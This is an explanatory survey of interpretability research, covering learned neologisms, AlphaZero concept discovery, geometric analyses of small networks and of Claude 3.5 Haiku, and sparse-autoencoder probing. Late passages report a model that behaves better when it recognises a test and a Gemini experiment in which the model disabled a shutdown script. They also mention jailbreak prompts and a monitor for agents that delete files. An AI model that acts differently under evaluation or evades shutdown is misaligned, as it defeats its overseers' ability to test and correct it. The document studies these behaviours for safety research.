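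Next they built a set of examples from 700 everyday questions. A stronger model answered each question three times in a way that showed the concept, for instance by flattering the user. They added the request "Give me a ~concept answer" to each question, where "~concept" stands for the new token. They paired each answer with one that showed the model's default behaviour.

In training, only the new embedding E changes. If x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer that shows the concept and y⁻ the default answer, training looks for the E that minimises the average of a loss

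L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss falls when y⁺ becomes more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to y⁻. Every other parameter in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, a method they call self-verbalization. They asked for synonyms and posed twelve open questions, such as what "~concept" responses are like. A second model condensed the replies into a single instruction. None of the training examples described the concept, so the model had to turn a learned behaviour into a description.

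Such a description could be pure invention, so they checked it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description or synonym and measured whether the same behaviour appeared. The score is the share of the gap between default behaviour and the training examples that the replacement closes:

score = (result − default) / (training examples − default)

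Seven simple concepts gave these results on 100 new questions:

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuse of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

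The descriptions are good on average, but a model can evidently learn a word without being able to explain it. Gemma followed the word for overusing "like" perfectly well, yet its description of the word reproduced less than a third of the effect.

The 127 percent figure for wrong answers shows a weakness in the test. The description included instructions to reply with, for example, a random word or string of characters, and a judge will mark such replies wrong whatever the new word means. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description produces the measured behaviour, but the description may also include things that were never part of the concept.

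### Synonyms that work only for models

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. The researchers took this for a mistake but tried it anyway. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One tiramisu recipe read, in part, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened replies from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asking Gemma outright for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same clipped tone, so in that respect "lack" was the better description.

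Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Another example is "unrivaled", which made answers more flattering and closed 25 percent of the gap. These words support the premise that models and people can attach different meanings to the same word. A human comparison would strengthen the evidence, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out.

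Some of the other synonyms may come from the word that training started with. The word for overusing "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it ("solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single") had almost no effect on the model's answers. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Those synonyms did shorten the answers, so the starting word may not fully explain them. To rule out its influence, a researcher could train the same concept from several starting words and keep only the synonyms that recur.

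People already had all seven concepts. A harder test used a property with no everyday name. An answer had this property if a stronger Gemini model assigned it a higher probability than Gemini's ordinary answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when prompted with the new word, and 28 percent of the time when given five examples in the prompt instead. Combining this word with new words for "short" and "containing numbers" also worked better than giving examples, with a combined score of 0.48 against 0.39. So a word can give people control over a property that they would struggle to describe, although they still have to find out what the probable answers have in common.

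Later researchers have mostly developed the method as a way to control models, as in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes training a new token on text about a concept, such as the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower with the name replaced throughout, instead of on examples of behaviour. In the original design, the new word appeared only in requests of the form "Give me a ~concept answer", so a model might learn little more than a switch that turns a behaviour on. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) addresses this by training the word in several kinds of question. It also trains the numbers that let the model produce the word itself. In the 2025 experiments, Gemma could read the new words but never write them.

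### How researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked inside the model for concepts that chess players did not have.

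They took positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two late versions of the program, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves. For each position, the search provides the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. Let z⁺ be the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ the activation after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers represented a concept as a vector v of the same length, chosen so that

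v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as present throughout the line AlphaZero chose as in the line it rejected. If the plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which leaves most of them at zero. Adding rejected lines that branch off a move or two later narrows the choice further.

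Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice, first for teachability. For each vector, they collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, which they call prototypes. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than a fifth of those prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. If the vector captured something general, the student should improve on positions it had not seen, and by more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. For the concepts they report in detail, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes taught the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

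The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild v from k directions of each kind:

novelty = (error using human-game directions) − (error using AlphaZero-game directions)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of those remaining. About seventeen of a thousand candidates would pass both filters.

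Each filter can let through concepts it was meant to exclude. The student was an earlier version of the teacher, so its progress doesn't show that a person could learn the same thing. The novelty score compares games people have played with games AlphaZero has played, so a plan that grandmasters understand but seldom choose could pass as new.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world title holders. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept to set a baseline. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and never told the players which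 concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Of the thirteen concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the published standard error suggests. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

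The design also cannot show that the players learned these particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply look harder for quiet or counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who already routinely search for unobvious ideas. They controlled for something similar with the student networks by training some on random positions, but they had no equivalent control for the grandmasters. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then took the same final test would show how much of the gain was specific to the concepts.

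### A word may name a behaviour

The language model experiments have a different problem, which is that a researcher trains a new word on answers, and any embedding that makes those answers likely will satisfy the training objective. The word might act through one representation or through twenty. So a researcher can't use the method directly to learn what an unexplained feature means, such as the one in Llama 3.2 1B that fires on Japanese and on pieces of Bulgarian words. The researcher could steer with the feature and train a word on the resulting text, but the word would then describe what the feature does when someone turns it up, which may differ from what normally activates it.

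In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues concede that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They propose judging a word by whether people can use it to communicate something useful. Suppose the model's concept of a good answer matches the human one, except that longer answers count as better. A user could then ask for an answer that is good in the model's sense but short, and check whether the result is better. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants better answers, but weak for someone checking whether a model has a hidden goal, because two very different internal mechanisms could produce the same good answers.

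The objection is weaker against the AlphaZero study, where the concept vectors come from activations. Satisfying the inequalities would not by itself show that a vector captures anything general. The teachability filter provides some evidence that it does, because positions chosen with an arbitrary vector should not help a student with new positions.

### Who has time to learn

Learning from a model is slow. The four grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles, and together covered thirteen concepts. The audit of Qwen3-32B left roughly 65,000 to 130,000 neuron poles unexplained. If each pole took as much effort as one of those concepts, learning them all would take 20,000 to 40,000 experts. Most of the poles may turn out to be trivial, but even a small fraction would be too many to teach this way.

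Supporters can answer that nobody has to learn every concept. A student network can discard most candidates before a person sees them, and a researcher might also treat the network's failures as a reason to stop. Once a few people have learned and named a concept, they can teach it to others with far less effort, as chess players do with "fork" and "pin". This answer is plausible, though the grandmaster study did not test whether a player who had learned a concept could teach it to someone else.

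Finding suitable experts may be harder outside chess. Chess ratings identify the people closest to AlphaZero's level, and a chess puzzle has a best move. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Grace Huckins, science has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzle. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, and hopes that new tools will break them into manageable pieces. Been Kim, who co-wrote the vocabulary papers and the AlphaZero study, accepts that the attempt may fail but thinks it is urgent, because she wants her children's generation to keep the satisfaction of understanding something deeply.

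### Finding the move without stating the idea

In one of the study's puzzles, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens the cover around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn advance.

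Anyone who follows the moves can understand that explanation, but it covers only one position. A second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both puzzles involve exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. They say this description may be incomplete and that it isn't clear what makes these positions a single concept for AlphaZero. They also compared the concept's vector with vectors for known ideas and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called one of the ideas useful but "not natural".

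Schut and colleagues defend teaching by example. Coaches already use themed puzzles to teach chess, and any description in existing words will make a new idea sound like an old one. Solving unseen puzzles is also better evidence that a player has learned an idea than repeating an explanation of it. Still, a player's skill is of limited help to a colleague who has to decide whether a model is safe to use, because the colleague can't inspect the player's intuition. Newsroom America notes that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they couldn't explain to their peers.

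The grandmasters chose moves and wrote down their reasoning, but they did not sort new positions by concept. A sorting test would help show what they learned. If they could separate positions that belong to AlphaZero's concept from equally difficult ones that don't, they would have learned the concept itself, even if they couldn't put it into words. If they failed, their better scores might reflect only a general feel for how AlphaZero plays.

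## The view that a representation can be described without being named

The researchers who studied AlphaZero could say exactly where its concepts were but were much less sure what those concepts meant. Some researchers find this acceptable, arguing that anyone who can locate, measure and change a representation already has a scientific description of it, and that its human meaning can be worked out later.

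Pierucci and colleagues make the fullest case that a representation can be described without being named. Their case rests on separating designation, which identifies the representation under study, from interpretation, or translation, which states in human concepts what distinction it encodes. A designation might be a set of coordinates, a geometric description or the procedure that isolates the representation. Researchers often do both at once, as when they train a probe for a category they have already named. Pierucci and colleagues think this habit skews the search towards familiar concepts, and they also argue that finite descriptions cover only some of the distinctions a network could make. They therefore want to find the representation first and ask what it means afterwards.

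### From recurring structure to meaning

The procedure starts with a structure that recurs in the activations, such as a direction, a curve, a cluster or a pattern spread over several layers. The researcher does not guess what it stands for.

The researcher then intervenes. If Z is the value of the candidate representation and Y is some measurable outcome, the test is whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

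where "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. Y need not be anything familiar, provided the researcher defines it precisely and always measures it the same way.

Almost any large push to the activations will change the output, so this test needs controls. The researcher also pushes by the same amount in random directions, checks whether the text stays fluent, and repeats the experiment on other prompts. Removing a representation takes care too, because setting it to zero may not get rid of it. If a model stores the days of the week around a circle, for example, zero could be the centre, which represents no day and which the model may never produce. Pierucci and colleagues also want researchers to confirm effects on fresh data, because anyone who tests a thousand candidates against a hundred outcomes will find some striking pairs by chance.

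Next comes geometry. The researcher measures how many dimensions the structure occupies, what lies near it and whether its shape persists from layer to layer. Sometimes a fixed operation T may combine two representations into a third:

T(ξ₁, ξ₂) ≈ ξ₃

This is informative only if T also works on cases that the researcher did not use to find it.

The researcher looks for a human meaning only after describing the representation. A representation may have no human counterpart if it is reproducible across contexts, interventions show that it affects the computation or the output, and semantic methods explain it weakly or inconsistently even though its structure is stable.

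Pierucci and colleagues propose this procedure but do not report running it, and their examples are hypothetical. One is a "latent attractor", a region of activation space towards which unrelated inputs converge for no reason anyone can state. Another is a set of seemingly unrelated internal states that a researcher could swap for one another without changing what the model does next. In the nearest real cases, researchers worked out a network's geometry in detail and did find a meaning.

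### A network that adds by turning

The best-known case is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those pairs, but began to add the other 70 percent correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

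When the researchers looked inside, they saw activations rise and fall in regular waves as the input number increased. The network had learned to turn each number a into pairs of values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Each pair is a point on a circle, and k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around it. The network then combined the values for a and b in a way that matches two identities from school trigonometry:

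cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Take the simplest circle, with k = 1. The number 50 sits at 159.3 degrees and 80 at 254.9 degrees. The first identity gives

(−0.935)(−0.261) − (0.354)(−0.965) = 0.586

which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees, the angle of 17. Multiplying and subtracting four numbers has turned one angle by the other.

The network scores each candidate answer c using cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct. The simplest circle alone would hardly separate the correct answer, 17, from its neighbour 18, which would score 0.998. The network instead adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The correct answer gets 1 on every circle, while 18 gets 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If the circles count equally, 17 totals 5 and 18 totals about −2.

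The interventions strongly support this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores, its prediction error rose sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the five frequencies cut the error by 70 percent. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that the last layer uses. Keeping only those directions halved the error, and removing only those directions made the network perform worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

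These tests, with the unused frequencies as controls, are the kind Pierucci and colleagues ask for. However, a representation's coordinates may not carry over to another network. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it adopts. "Frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52" therefore identifies a representation in one trained network, and a second network trained on the same task may use others. The geometric description, numbers placed around circles, applies to both.

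### Right answers from a different calculation

A network's answers don't settle which description of its insides is correct. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had a simplified design that gives every input the same fixed attention. These networks also placed numbers on circles and learned the task, but they seemed to take the average of the two points instead of adding the two angles. The average lies inside the circle, along the line that runs midway between the two points, and that line is enough to work out the sum. Zhong's group called this method Pizza and the earlier one Clock. The two give different scores to a candidate c:

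Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so the average of each pair is the centre. A single circle can't distinguish such pairs, even though the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Several circles can, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. A Pizza network got 33 percent of answers right with one circle and 91 percent with three.

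Zhong and colleagues distinguished the methods by examining the scores behind the answers. When they isolated single circles in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have been fairly satisfied with 75 percent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found a similar overlap in artificial data, where the mathematics of each method could explain 81 percent of the variance produced by the other. A geometric description, like a verbal label, can fit well and still be wrong, so researchers have to test it against rival descriptions.

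The Pizza method also had a step that researchers verified before they understood how it worked. The average points along half the angle that the network needs, so something must double the angle. Zhong's group fed every possible input to the network's main processing block, recorded the outputs, and showed that the block does the doubling. How it does so remained unexplained until *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) took up the question. This is an example of identifying something before explaining it, but the researchers already knew what the step achieved and were missing only the mechanism.

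Even the contrast between Clock and Pizza is now disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of the networks that Zhong's group published and trained hundreds more. Just after the attention step, the neurons of the supposed Clock network formed the same filled disc as those of the Pizza network. The researchers conclude that both designs run the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise naturally in training.

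McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) offer a third description in an earlier paper from much the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each circle in the networks narrows the answer to a group of numbers that sit close together on it, and combining several circles identifies the correct one. This description led to the new prediction that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the results matched it.

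Within about three years, researchers interpreted these networks as adding angles, averaging points and intersecting groups of numbers. All three interpretations refer to the same waves at the same frequencies, and the results of removing those frequencies hold under any of them. This is a good reason to record designations separately from interpretations. The range of interpretations is also sobering, because these networks are tiny and perform a task that mathematicians understand completely.

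### The curve that counts characters

A much larger example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released to the public. Many documents wrap their text at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text must predict when the next word will no longer fit on the line. The tokens it receives don't record how many characters they contain. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model tracks the number of characters in a line.

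Researchers wrapped ordinary prose at many different widths and averaged a language model's activations at each character position in a line, from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among these 150 averages, which formed a twisting curve resembling a helix within those dimensions. Ten features from a dictionary of ten million covered the curve in overlapping stretches. For instance, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters into a line, and another from about 45 to 65.

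A probe that looked for the count along a single straight line also did well, explaining 98.5 percent of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model does not store the count that way. A probe can show that information is present and still misrepresent its shape.

When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions got worse mainly where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they removed random sets of six dimensions. They also changed the count directly. One prompt stopped 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50, where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit and the model predicted a line break. By replacing the activation's count with the average for a different position, they could change whether the model broke the line.

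The curve's shape also helps explain how the model uses it. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Some rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. A single number can't be rotated, which is one reason the model needs more than one dimension. One of these rotating heads responds similarly with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist.

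The researchers also used the mechanism to create an illusion. In listings of changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark a place where it can make sense to restart counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the symbols, and the model failed to predict the line break correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had a milder effect.

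Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B, which places line breaks an average of 13.5 characters off target. They trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without showing it the correct breaks. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on correct breaks. This is strong evidence that the geometric description captures something the model relies on.

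When Todd and colleagues copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Training towards the helix had evidently changed something else that affected the error, which the geometric description left out. They found the same pattern in questions such as "What month is four months after June?", where training on geometry doubled the model's accuracy but copying in the improved circles barely helped.

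### When the meaning came first

The Claude study followed a different order from the one Pierucci and colleagues recommend. The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress because, they write, "we did not understand what we were looking for". They had trained probes on a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model represents separately.

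The researchers started with dozens of sparse features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but reading the passages that activated them did not reveal how they differed. The differences became clear when the researchers tested the features on artificially wrapped text and plotted each one against the number of characters in the line. They drew the curve by averaging over that same number, so they had a human concept, character count, before they had the geometry. They say their approach is straightforward for known quantities but hard to carry out for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

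This is a problem for the procedure because its geometric stage may often depend on an interpretation. A researcher who had never thought of counting characters could not have averaged the activations that way and might never have seen the curve. Gurnee and colleagues call for methods that find such shapes without requiring researchers to specify the quantity first.

The features also show how little the third mark establishes. Before the tests on wrapped text, they recurred across documents, took part in the model's calculation and had no satisfactory label, so they would have been plausible candidates for a representation beyond human concepts. They turned out to mean "between 35 and 55 characters into the line". Automatic labelling has a similar weakness in open models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that the labels for features involved in counting often miss what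 those features do. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later prove to have an ordinary meaning. A candidate has the third mark because current methods have failed to translate it, and it can lose the mark if a better method or a luckier guess succeeds.

### Whether mathematics is another translation

Angles, circles and remainders are human concepts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises the modular addition network as representing numbers as rotations and combining them, an idea familiar to anyone who has read a clock. A critic could say that these studies still interpreted the representations, by translating them into mathematics instead of English. Pierucci and colleagues give this objection some support, since they list mathematics, computer code and diagrams alongside ordinary language as ways people describe things.

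The critic is right that both examples are successes of translation, and supporters of better tools can fairly claim them. Neither is evidence that researchers can make similar progress on a representation that has no human meaning.

A mathematical statement can describe the form of a representation without identifying what it stands for. "These activations lie on a twisting curve in six dimensions" would be true whether the curve tracked characters, words or something nobody has thought of. "Position on the curve is the number of characters since the last line break" identifies what the curve represents. The difference is hard to see in the modular addition network because what that network represents is itself mathematical. It is clearer in the language model, where a researcher could be right about the shape of the curve and wrong about what it tracks.

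A designation still depends on human concepts, but it uses them to describe where a representation is, what shape it has and what it does. It makes no claim about content, so it can't contain a confabulated meaning. It can still be wrong if the researcher picks out the wrong unit, as with the straight-line probe, or fits the wrong formula, such as by applying the Clock formula to a Pizza network.

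### What a researcher can predict without a name

The simplest way to refer to a representation is by its address, such as the layer and number of the Llama 3.2 1B feature that fires on both Japanese and pieces of Bulgarian words. Other researchers can use the address to find the feature and repeat an experiment on it, but not to predict whether it will fire on Finnish. To find that out, they would have to run the model on Finnish text.

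Measuring the effects of an intervention lets researchers predict more. Suppose that raising some unnamed representation makes an AI agent more likely to delete files, that random changes of the same size don't, and that the effect holds on thousands of new tasks. If the representation is also high before the agent deletes files on its own, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever it is high. Nobody would need to know what the representation means to use the monitor, because the outcome it warns about can be described in ordinary words. Pierucci and colleagues have this kind of use in mind when they suggest that AI safety may sometimes have to rely on control before understanding.

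Knowing a representation's geometry also lets researchers make predictions about untested points. A researcher who knew the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not that it represented a character count, could push the activations to various points along it and record how likely a line break became. They could then estimate the effect at points in between. But they could not write a sentence that would put the model at a chosen point on the curve, because they would not know to count characters.

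The examples suggest that interpretation matters most when a researcher wants to predict what happens in new situations. Gurnee and colleagues thought of testing "@@" because they knew which heads counted characters and looked at what else those heads responded to. McCracken's group could say how many circles a network would need for moduli of very different sizes because they had an explanation of what the circles were for. Neither group would have thought of its experiment from a list of addresses and measured effects.

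This limits how far anyone should trust the alarm on the file-deleting agent. The alarm would be reliable on tasks like the ones in the test, but on a different kind of task the same representation might lead to different behavior. Without an interpretation, the researchers would have little idea which tasks to worry about. They would also catch only the outcomes they had thought to measure. If they recorded deleted files but not leaked passwords, they could miss a representation that led to leaks.

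Pierucci and colleagues treat designation as the first of several stages. The later stages are measurement, causal tests, a map of related representations, partial translation and, where possible, full understanding. A researcher who stops at an early stage keeps a record that others can take up later, as happened with the unexplained step in the Pizza network.

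## The view that researchers should stop translating and test what works

Some researchers think interpretability work should mostly aim to produce practical tools, like the alarm on the file-deleting agent. They would pick a concrete task, such as catching harmful requests, try the simplest methods first, and count a new method as progress only if it does the task better than the old ones. They would judge translation by the same test. This view gained support in 2025, after a team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes on a task the team had expected to suit them.

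### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that this measure can mislead, using artificial data made from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading designs they tried explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

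In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a different kind of test. They wanted a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability, so they chose detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They expected autoencoders to help most on prompts unlike those in the training data. A probe on raw activations can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones, but a probe limited to a few clean features should have fewer accidental patterns to use.

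The team used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards) to some harmful prompts and made others innocuous, for instance by asking only how many words the harmful text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

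The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using only the best autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. With about twenty features, it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

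The autoencoders also lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

A result on one task could be a fluke. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoder probes with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. They imagined a researcher who tries every available method on a task, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then runs it on a separate test set. They calculated this researcher's average score with only the standard methods, then again with autoencoder probes added. When data were plentiful and balanced, the researcher picked an autoencoder probe on 14 tasks, and adding the probes lowered the average score slightly.

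Autoencoder probes did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. Validation data would be a poor guide when training labels were wrong or the kind of text changed, so in those two settings the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with a standard one. The autoencoder probe did worse on average. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's informal account, describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared once the team found a stronger method to compare against.

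These results are good evidence that researchers who have a concept and labelled examples of it should start with a probe. They are much weaker evidence about concepts nobody has thought of, because every task began with a human category. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this distinction explains most of the conflicting results. They think autoencoders may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones.

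In the Google DeepMind study, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked and found that only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. They removed the difference before running the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an autoencoder, by reading the passages on which an ordinary probe scored highest. With either tool, someone had to translate by reading examples and recognising what they had in common.

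### The pragmatic programme

By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team had made this lesson a general policy. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier worked out how a small network adds numbers by rotating angles, one of the most complete translations so far. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said the most ambitious version of that kind of translation is "probably dead".

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to start with a real goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try simple methods first, including rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. The team also encourages open-ended exploration within a time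 limit, ideally two weeks. By the deadline, researchers have to turn what they found into a prediction that doesn't depend on interpretability terms. If they can't, the team advises them to move on or extend the deadline once.

In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests had dropped to zero, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple direction, and the researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised a test.

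But they did need to know roughly what the direction meant. According to Google DeepMind, several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not bring out the hidden misbehaviour. Someone who used one of those directions and saw no misbehaviour might have concluded that the model was safe. The 8 percent figure is informative only if the intervention removed the model's awareness of the test and did not cause the misbehaviour in some other way.

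Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

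*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this approach on the grounds that interpretability methods require more resources than the methods they compete with. It argues that the projects that survive will be the ones that beat a benchmark, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small, practical steps.

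The Google DeepMind team can answer part of this criticism, because some of its proxy tasks do require understanding. In one, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. But the team concedes that researchers can do well on a proxy task and still fail at the real problem it stands for. For example, a lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" would pass many tests but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

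### Why a short explanation may not exist

Google DeepMind's results don't rule out that a better autoencoder would have won. In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that any method that works up from small parts can explain a large model. They compare such models to the weather. Meteorologists study larger patterns rather than individual molecules, because a system with enormous numbers of weakly connected parts behaves in ways that nobody could foresee from the parts.

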